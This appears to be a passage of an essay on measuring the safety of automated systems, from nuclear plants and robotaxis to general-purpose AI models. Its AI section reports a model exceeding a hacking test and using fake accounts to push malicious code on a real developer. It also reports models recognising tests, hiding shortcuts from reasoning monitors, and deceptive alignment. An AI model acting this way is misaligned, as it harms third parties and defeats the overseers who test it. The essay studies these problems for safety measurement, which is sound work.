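A poor estimate can also direct money to the wrong part. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B fail together. B fails at a rate of 1 in 100 and C at 1 in 100,000. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, C seems to cause all the risk. If the program actually fails at a rate of 1 in 100, and independently of B, the total is

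(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.00001 = 0.00011,

and C contributes only 9 per cent of it. The engineers could spend a fortune perfecting C while the risk hardly changed. Finding a measure that lowers the risk therefore requires at least a rough measurement.

HSE says the rule does not require standards to rise continually, and it allows companies to relax controls if a hazard turns out to be less dangerous than people thought. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that in the nuclear industry the rule sometimes works as a "ratchet" anyway. In 2006 the industry's regulator lowered its dose targets because companies had made their plants safer and average doses had fallen, although its estimates of the danger had barely changed. The regulator aims for a public dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year, which it gets by dividing a one in a million annual risk of death by an assumed 5 per cent risk per sievert.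 The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

The taskforce wanted to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of plain proportion. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026. The United States may go further. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to drop a similar principle, which requires companies to keep doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can. One radiation health physicist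 told Brumfiel that the principle was a fair idea but had in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. Dropping it seems excessive to me, since a clearer definition of "reasonable" would deal with the same complaint and keep the cheap improvements.

### Improvements that nobody can confirm

Each improvement leaves less harm to count, which makes the next one harder to detect. Suppose that we know a fleet's death rate and expect N deaths over a certain distance. If engineers halve the rate, the expected number falls to N/2. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever its average, so it is easier to compare square roots. In a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the result has to be 1.96 standard deviations from √N. For a real halving to pass the test 80 per cent of the time, its expected result has to be another 0.84 standard deviations away:

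√N − √(N/2) = (1.96 + 0.84) × ½ = 1.40.

The left side is 0.293√N, so N = (1.40 / 0.293)², or about 23. Detecting that a death rate has halved therefore requires enough distance to expect about 23 deaths at the old rate. If the old rate is estimated from an equal distance, each period must cover enough distance to expect about 46 deaths at the old rate.

The table compares the 2023 American rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles with a rate one-tenth as high. Waymo drives about four million miles a week, and all American drivers drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year.

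| Deaths per 100 million miles before the improvement | Miles needed to detect a halving | Time for Waymo | Time for all American drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 1.8 billion | 9 years | 5 hours |
| 0.126 | 18 billion | 88 years | 2 days |

Most single measures cut the rate by much less than half. Detecting a 10 per cent reduction takes enough miles to expect about 745 deaths, or 59 billion miles at the higher rate. Burton points out on the University of York page that engineers would also have to repeat any distance-based test after every change to the system.

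A fleet could therefore keep getting safer long after deaths become too rare to confirm the improvement. It could also get more dangerous without anyone noticing. At the lower rate in the table, detecting that the death rate has doubled would take about nine billion miles, or 44 years of Waymo's driving. If a new protection backfired in the way Amalberti fears, counting deaths would not reveal it in time.

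Aviation is getting close to this point. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Detecting a further halving would take 129 million flights, or a little over three years of world traffic. If the rate halved every decade, then two decades from now the next halving would take about 13 years to detect at today's traffic, longer than the decade it would take to happen. A single airline or aircraft model reaches this point much sooner.

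Accident counts for single years are already almost useless for judging whether flying has become safer. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reports that fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, and calls this a significant achievement. If the underlying rate had not changed, 14 accidents would still split at least this unevenly between the two years about 18 per cent of the time. IATA, which defines accidents differently, counted a rise from 7 to 8. Deaths rose in both counts, mainly because one crash killed 260 people.

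### Can near misses stand in for harm?

The obvious remedy is to count near misses, as the Department of Transportation does with runway incursions. In a well-known American study of 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors, researchers recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. With 11 near-crashes for every crash, detecting that near-crashes have halved takes about an eleventh of the distance. But people care about near misses because of the harm they predict:

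harm rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss ends in harm.

Halving the near misses halves the harm only if the chance that a near miss leads to harm stays the same, and it may not. A seat belt reduces harm without preventing any near misses. Near misses can also increase without a matching increase in harm. IATA reports that incidents in which false GPS signals misled aircraft rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, yet in 2025 no airliner crashed through loss of control in flight. Backup systems on board probably helped, but the hazard count and the accident count clearly measured different things.

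Relying on such substitutes can be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers finally ran a large trial, patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

Researchers therefore have to show that when a measure reduced near misses, it also reduced serious harm by a similar proportion. Showing that drivers or airports with more near misses have more accidents is not enough. Feng Guo and colleagues found a strong relationship between near-crashes and crashes in the 100-car data, but most of those crashes were minor. Their finding gives some support for using near-crashes to predict minor crashes, but much less for using them to predict deaths. Waymo's record shows why this matters,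 since its death rate, which is based on few deaths, is not as far below the human rate as its serious injury rate seems to be.

Near-miss counts can be distorted, just as injury rates can when companies use them to award bonuses. If pilots report near misses voluntarily, an airline whose pilots are more willing to report will look more dangerous. If a car company counts hard braking as a near miss, its engineers can lower the count by making the car brake more gently, which could cause a collision. Sensors and fixed definitions solve the reporting problem, but engineers may still be tempted to lower the count without improving the driving.

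Researchers could validate near misses as a measure of safety on American roads. Enough people die there each year to check whether places that reduced near-crashes, for example at junctions, later had fewer deaths. A driverless fleet could then use the same measure, although its software may have kinds of accident that human drivers do not. The check is hardly possible for reactors, which have too few accidents to compare with the near misses. Amalberti adds that disasters in very safe systems often come from a combination of factors that nobody thought worth reporting. Near misses at a reactor still help operators find faults to fix, but a fall in their number cannot show how much safer the reactor has become.

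## Can the safety of general-purpose AI models be measured?

A driverless car does one job, but people use general-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini to answer medical questions, to write software, and as agents that operate a computer for hours with little supervision. Counting harm worked for Waymo on city streets because five conditions roughly held, all of which are weaker for AI models. People agreed on what a crash was, Waymo knew how far its cars had driven, the miles came from real trips, the software stayed similar enough for old miles to count as evidence, and the cars did not drive better when someone was keeping count.

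### An agreed outcome

Harm from an AI model can be harder to identify than a car crash, which leaves damage that police everywhere recognise. It often happens later and somewhere else, after a person has acted on the model's output. If a patient takes the wrong dose after consulting both a chatbot and a pharmacist, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused the mistake. Developers also worry that a model could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, which has never happened. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

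Some harmful acts by AI models are definite enough that they can be counted. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the company Anthropic, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. For instance, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

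Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent. This is a proper measurement, but the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would do such things for an ordinary customer.

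### A known exposure

AI use has no unit of measurement as good as miles are for driving, and even miles are crude. A conversation may be a question about a recipe or a day of unsupervised work on a company's servers, so the choice of unit can greatly change a rate.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which an outside partner had mistakenly connected Claude to the open internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and may have believed it, when it gained access to real systems. A first scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and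 no others as serious.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests where Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts searched | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 2,500. The last rate is arithmetically correct, but it includes a great many transcripts in which Claude could not have reached an outside system. Counting those transcripts lowers the rate without providing evidence that Claude is safer.

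The larger search may also have missed incidents. It found all four known ones, but a search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would do the same about 5 per cent of the time.

### Tests that represent use

For statistical testing, Ladkin and Littlewood required the test inputs to have the same distribution as the inputs in use. Waymo can come close to this by driving in the cities where it will carry passengers. But a developer can't restrict a general-purpose model to a few known situations without losing most of its usefulness, and customers keep finding new uses for it.

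Even very similar inputs can produce different results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. On average, these five models would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, 86 per cent of the time.

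The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have answered the same question correctly 16 times in a row only 70 per cent of the time (0.978^16). The actual figure was 92.4 per cent, because the model tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. Repeating a question therefore reveals very little, and a tester needs different questions.

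Models can also do well on some questions and fail a nearly identical one. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced only 11 failures in 324 attempts. A tester who tried only those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

The exam measures consistency rather than harm, because mistakes such as miscounting mugs injure nobody. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. People answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on one try. The main lesson is that a high average on a test set can hide particular inputs that models fail nearly every time, and one of those inputs might matter a great deal in high-stakes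 use.

### Forecasting outputs too rare to see

A popular model answers far more queries than anyone can test, so a harmful output might never appear in testing yet appear regularly in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict such outputs from the test queries that come closest to producing them.

The researchers first estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model will respond with a specified harmful output, which they call the elicitation probability. It may be one in a million, too low to observe by asking the question a few hundred times. But a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can often calculate the probability of a particular response, or of a revealing keyword in it, without waiting for it to appear.

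The next step uses only the queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests how the maximum should grow as the number of queries increases. If p is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries, the method amounts to assuming that, for large n,

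−ln p = K n^(−s),

where the researchers fit the constants K and s to the highest results in the test. In other words, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of p by the same proportion.

Suppose, for illustration, that the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. The forecast extends this pattern, cutting the number of zeros by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

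| Queries | Highest chance of the harmful output from any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A tester who read one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the harmful output. But a million queries would probably include one that produces it about once in every 15 attempts.

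Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. An error that large would be unacceptable in a crash rate, but such a forecast is a big improvement on a test that found no failures, which can't be used to estimate how bad the worst query will be.

Forecasting how common dangerous queries are is harder than forecasting the highest probability. In the example, suppose the logarithm shrinks by a quarter at each step instead of a third. The highest probability among 100,000 queries is then about one in 180, so the forecast of one in 60 was off by a factor of three. But queries as dangerous as one in 60 turn up once in 660,000 queries instead of once in 100,000, so the forecast of their frequency was off by a factor of nearly seven. Jones and colleagues saw the same effect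 when they replaced their own method with a log-normal curve, which moderately underestimated the highest probabilities but severely underestimated the frequencies.

Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating from repaired bugs is weaker here because this method forecasts to only a hundred or a thousand times as many queries as were tested, and researchers can check some of the forecasts by running the larger test. Its main weakness is that it assumes future queries come from the same population as the test queries, but someone deliberately looking for a harmful output does not choose queries at random. The forecast also covers only outputs that somebody thought to specify, and it applies only if the model has not changed since the test.

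### A system that stays the same

AI models change even faster than driverless cars. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in late July 2026 and published their results in November, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out between those dates. Google had also withdrawn one of the models they had used to develop the questions and was redirecting requests to its successor. A hospital that had tested the old model could have ended up using a different one.

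Even one version of a model can behave differently depending on how much a customer sets it to reason before answering. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 44.7 per cent of the question families when Google's researchers set its reasoning to high, and 8.0 per cent when they set it to the minimum. Any safety figure therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and presumably also to the tools and instructions that a customer has given it.

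An airliner's manufacturer can rely on experience with earlier models because most of the design carries over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly gives experience with earlier AI models as one reason for thinking that a hidden problem in the new ones is unlikely. This is reasonable, but nobody can list the differences between two neural networks the way engineers can list the changes to an aircraft. Anthropic also acknowledges that its argument is limited because capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

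### Behaviour that does not depend on being tested

A wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but software can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look contrived.

AISI measured test recognition by asking Anthropic's models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, 45.5 per cent. Between the two models, the rate at which they mentioned unasked that they were being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Anyone who relied on these remarks would have concluded that test recognition was becoming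 rarer, when it had more than tripled.

The ability to tell tests from ordinary use seems to be common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This doesn't prove that the models act on the difference, and the classifier might be detecting something superficial, such as the style of the prompts. But experiments cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly.

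A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share w of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If it misbehaves at a rate r the rest of the time, testers will measure

measured rate = (1 − w) × r.

If w, the share of tests the model recognises, is 45.5 per cent, the true rate is 1.8 times the measured one. Many safety engineers already work with larger errors. If w is 99 per cent, the true rate is a hundred times the measured one. The correction assumes that the model recognises tests of dangerous behaviour as often as harmless ones. Tests for catastrophic behaviour are probably among the least realistic, because testers can't give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe. If the model recognises nearly all of those tests, an average of 45.5 per cent can't be used to correct their results.

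Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the tests. Only an improvement from training would also protect customers.

An improvement can be misleading even when a model is not responding to a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The number of admitted shortcuts can fall because a model takes fewer of them or because it stops admitting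 them, much as a company's recorded injury rate falls when workers stop reporting injuries. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Safety cases for AI models

Tests alone can't support a strong claim of safety, so developers have begun to write something like the safety cases used in older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases now appear in the policies of leading AI companies, and tries to rebuild them with methods from established safety engineering. Its worked example is about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing other aims.

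In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a forerunner of the August 2026 report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. The 2026 report divides its argument about misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developers did not intend, into eight claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

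Few of these claims are easy to express as numbers, so the cautious wording is probably better than false precision, but it obscures how the claims combine. Two checks provide much less assurance than they seem to if one cause can defeat both, as with a reactor's generator and pump. Here, that cause could be the model recognizing that it is being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges may happen more often than it believes.

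The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to how it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

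Their last doubt is the most serious, because a clean result is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. Suppose that assessors put the chance of a serious hidden fault at 10 per cent, and that their methods never raise a false alarm. If the methods catch 90 per cent of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1 per cent. If they catch 20 per cent, the chance falls only to 8.2 per cent.

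Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

The argument from limited capabilities is good as long as the limits hold, since a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, although it thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI doing AI research was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own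 early warning threshold. METR was most convinced by the models' limited capabilities, and that part of the argument gets weaker with each new model, so Anthropic will soon need better evidence about its safeguards and its models' aims.

### What software makes easier

Researchers can get better evidence about an AI model's misbehaviour than most accident investigators have had, because they can repeat the situation that led to it. They can keep a copy of the version that misbehaved, restore the conversation to the point just before it did so, and run it again as often as they like. Nobody can rerun the accident at Three Mile Island to see how often the operators would make the same mistake. By the rule of 3, 30,000 repetitions without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 times in that situation. Researchers can also change one detail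 at a time to find out what caused the behaviour.

Models also leave unusually complete records. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for one kind of incident, whereas most human drivers' near misses go unrecorded. Researchers can read a model's reasoning, calculate the probability of an answer it never gave, and look for patterns in its internal activity. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR worked with the companies' internal models and the models' raw reasoning.

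These advantages make some of the statistical argument against testing much weaker for AI models than for reactors, but they don't remove the argument about knowledge. Running a million copies of a model through the wrong test only measures the wrong thing very precisely. Inspection also helps only if people understand what they find, and no part of a neural network is as easy to interpret as the weight on a signal arm.

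Secrecy is a more avoidable problem. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and outsiders can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it. The assessment therefore does not yet meet the requirement that others can repeat a measurement. Cotra argues that companies and independent investigators should publish far more of the underlying evidence, partly so that scientists can judge the evaluators too. Some redactions are surely justified, but a company that wants the public to accept its safety claims has a strong reason to keep them few.

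### What would settle the matter

For harms that happen fairly often, developers could register forecasts, as Waymo could for closed lanes, and directly compare a model's behavior in tests and in real use. They might forecast, for example, how often a model will delete files without permission. Suppose the model did this in 1 of every 1,000 test tasks and 5 of every 1,000 real ones. About 3,000 tasks of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference, whether it arose because the model recognized the tests or because the tests were unrealistic. If forecasts proved accurate for several generations of models, people would have good reason to trust the next forecast, at least for the same kind of harm.

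Catastrophes can't supply that sort of feedback, so researchers would have to measure how good the assessors are. One group could train a set of models, some with hidden faults, and ask a separate group to find the faulty ones without telling them how many there are. Researchers already build models with hidden objectives for study. Assessors who found 59 out of 59 planted faults would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they catch at least 95 per cent of faults like those. They would also have to report their false alarms, because assessors could find every fault by flagging every model.

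Accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so finding the planted faults would be encouraging but not conclusive. Missing them would be easier to interpret. If the assessors missed half of the planted faults, finding no serious fault in a real model would lower a 10 per cent chance of one only to about 5 per cent. The reduction might be smaller if accidental faults are harder to find.

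## Does greater safety justify further automation?

Waymo's crash record has persuaded many people that computers should take over more driving, and perhaps other dangerous work too. Others conclude that computers shouldn't take over any of this work, including driving, because testing can prove so little. Both sides usually leave some of their premises unstated, which makes the mistakes in their arguments hard to see.

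### Two arguments that go too far

The argument for more automation runs roughly as follows:

1. People cause most accidents.
2. People can always make a dangerous activity safer.
3. Automation makes it safer.
4. People should make dangerous activities safer whenever they can.
5. Therefore, people should automate dangerous activities further.

The argument that greater safety justifies further automation applies as long as anyone left in the system can make a mistake. If it justifies driverless taxis, it also justifies driverless ambulances, and then removing the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck.

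The argument also assumes that the next piece of automation will reduce harm, which is the claim it most needs to prove. That may be true of a robotaxi on the streets of Phoenix but false of the same car at a freeway construction site. The second premise is often but not always true, and the best available improvement may not involve computers. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said in Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) that she was 18 times safer taking the train to work than driving. Bailey and Erickson (2019) complain in *Selling AI* that promoters of driverless cars have talked so much about saving lives that they have largely silenced discussion of other ways to save them.

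The opposite argument is shorter:

1. People should hand a dangerous task to a machine only if tests have fully shown that it is safe.
2. No test can fully show that a machine is safe.
3. Therefore, people should never hand a dangerous task to a machine.

The second premise is true, but nobody applies the first to human beings. A driving test lasts less than an hour. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, so it would take about 350 such lifetimes to drive the 275 million miles that the RAND Corporation calculated for driverless cars. If people had to meet this standard, nobody could be allowed to drive a car, fly an airliner or run a reactor, so the argument would rule out the activities themselves and not only their automation.

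A defender could reply that human drivers have a record of trillions of miles and that each new driver is much like earlier ones, while a new machine has no such record. This is a good reason to demand more evidence about a new machine than about a new driver, but not to rule out automation permanently, because machines can build up a record too.

A sound argument for automation has to rest on a narrower claim than the first argument does. The claim should be that a particular system, in stated operating conditions, will cause less harm than whatever people would otherwise use. The more harm would follow if that claim were wrong, the stronger the evidence has to be, and the argument has to take into account who would suffer that harm.

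### Safer than whom?

An automated car can be safer than the average driver even if its computer drives badly. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine an automated car with automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The braking prevents more deaths than the computer's bad driving causes, so the car looks like an improvement. They call this a "risk subsidy".

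| Car | Driver | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average car, without automatic braking | Person | 10 |
| New car with automatic braking | Person | 8 |
| The same new car | Computer | 9 |

The manufacturer could truthfully say that its automated car is 10 per cent safer than the average, with a death rate of 9 instead of 10. But the same car would have a death rate of 8 with a person driving, so automating the driving cancels half of the safety improvement from the brakes.

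Something like this may already have happened. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall, who estimated that early users of one driving automation feature crashed 11 per cent more often with it on than with it off. Their crash rate was still said to be much lower than that of American cars in general, most of which had less safety equipment. A risk subsidy can't explain much of Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's insurance claims were also far lower than those of people driving recent-model cars.

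An attentive driver is a harder benchmark than an average one. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) attributes 10 per cent of a sample of crashes to drivers who were drunk, drugged, ill or asleep, and another 23 per cent purely to failures of perception, such as distraction. A driver who never had either kind of crash would have a crash rate about a third below the average. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent below the average in the institute's later study, which would put it about 52 per cent below this driver's (1 − 0.32 / 0.67). This figure is rough because the sample dates from 2005 to 2007 and covers more serious crashes.

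The right comparison depends on the decision. A city considering robotaxis should compare them with whatever would otherwise carry their passengers, which may be a drunk driver but is more often a sober taxi driver or a bus. A carmaker deciding whether to replace the driver or assist them should compare the computer with a person driving the same car with help from its sensors and brakes. The average driver is the right benchmark only when automated cars would replace a representative sample of all driving.

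### What "human error" leaves out

Those who argue that people cause most accidents usually cite a statistic. For years NHTSA stated on its website that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes, and companies developing driverless cars repeated the claim.

The figure comes from a survey in which investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent, and could not determine it in the rest. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018) stresses that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Stanford CIS (2013), a centre for law and technology, reports that several NHTSA officials deliberately avoided mentioning causation.

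Attributing each crash to the last failure before it almost guarantees a high figure for drivers. Suppose a driver glances at a phone, drifts over the centre line and hits an oncoming car. The driver made the last mistake, so the crash counts towards the 94 per cent. But a barrier between the lanes would also have prevented the collision, and Sweden builds such barriers because it expects drivers to make this mistake. The survey listed road design as the critical reason in only about 1,000 of an estimated 2.2 million crashes. Its investigators also judged the vehicles mainly from the outside, yet a Maine resident sent the NHTSA note to the state legislature as evidence that vehicle inspections waste money.

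Homendy objected that the 94 per cent figure almost excused planners, engineers and regulators from responsibility, and that driverless car companies were using it to suggest that their cars would solve the problem. NHTSA removed the figure from its materials a few days after she criticised it in an interview.

Even if human error did cause 94 per cent of crashes, the figure would not show how many of them automation prevents. If automation prevents a share q of those crashes and adds new ones equal to a share a of the old total, then

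new crash rate / old crash rate = 1 − 0.94q + a.

Suppose human drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes and automation prevents half of those. If automation also adds new crashes at 10 per cent of the current crash rate, the overall rate falls by 37 per cent. If it adds them at 60 per cent of the current rate, the overall rate rises by 13 per cent. The argument for automation therefore depends on both how many crashes it prevents and how many it adds, and a survey of human drivers cannot measure the second.

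In 2020, the Insurance Institute tried to estimate how many crashes automated cars would prevent. It assumed they would avoid those caused by incapacity or perception errors alone, which make up about a third of the total. To prevent the rest, engineers would have to make the cars drive more cautiously than people do, for instance by slowing down near pedestrians even when the passenger is in a hurry. Teoh and colleagues later measured Waymo's crash rate and found a reduction about twice that large. The two results are compatible because the estimate was for cars that take the same risks as people, and Waymo's seem to take fewer. Counting a real fleet's crashes was far more informative than classifying human drivers' mistakes.

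Lists of human errors also omit the accidents that people prevent. If a driver sees a ball roll into the road and brakes before a child follows it, no investigator records the prevented accident.

### The person who is left to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers often automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but leave the parts they can't automate to people. The operator then has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills that they seldom use. So the operator has to handle the hardest parts of the job with little practice, and a more reliable machine can make this worse.

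A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 fits Bainbridge's description well, although she was writing about industrial plants. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* reports that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 and a half minutes, with his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. The car did not detect a truck crossing the road and hit it at 74 miles an hour. NHTSA concluded that the driver would have had time to react if he had been looking. An investigator could therefore record the crash as human error, although the automation had made that error much more likely.

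Carmakers are now selling more capable systems of the same type. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes systems that can drive the whole way to a destination while the owner watches the road, ready to take control instantly. If the owner has to intervene once in 10,000 miles, they might go most of a year without an emergency and then have a second or two to deal with one.

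Bainbridge's argument counts against automation that relies on a person to take over. It does not count against emergency braking, which leaves the person driving and steps in when they make a mistake, or against a Waymo, whose passengers are not expected to take over. The danger is greatest between these two levels of automation, so a car may not become steadily safer as its computer does more of the driving. There may be a good argument for full automation even if partial automation is worse than an ordinary car, and success with a driving aid does not show that removing the driver would be safe.

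### One pilot instead of two

Autopilots already fly airliners for most of a long journey, and aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results.

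The researchers described how two pilots handle a flight, including emergencies such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a loss of cabin pressure. They then worked out what would change in each case if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two sets of experiments in realistic simulators.

A second pilot does several things that are hard to automate. In an earlier simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect the same range of problems as well as a second pilot can. A pilot may need up to 35 minutes after waking to think clearly, but may have only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask if the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet. In one of the experiments, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during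 the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot made a mistake when choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned. A count of pilot errors would include that mistake, but it would not show how often a second pilot catches such mistakes.

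The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety cannot currently be demonstrated, which is weaker than finding that flights with one pilot awake are more dangerous. In one experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, though few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake. The researchers also could not assess how well some of the systems being developed to support a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers gave them no details.

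EASA was still right to put the burden of proof on the manufacturers. Airliners with two pilots are already so safe that there is little safety left to gain, and the researchers expected no clear economic benefit under the present limits on working hours. Trying the idea and counting accidents would reveal a mistake very slowly. At the recent rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, it would take about 64 million flights to detect a doubling of that rate, which is more than a year and a half of worldwide traffic.

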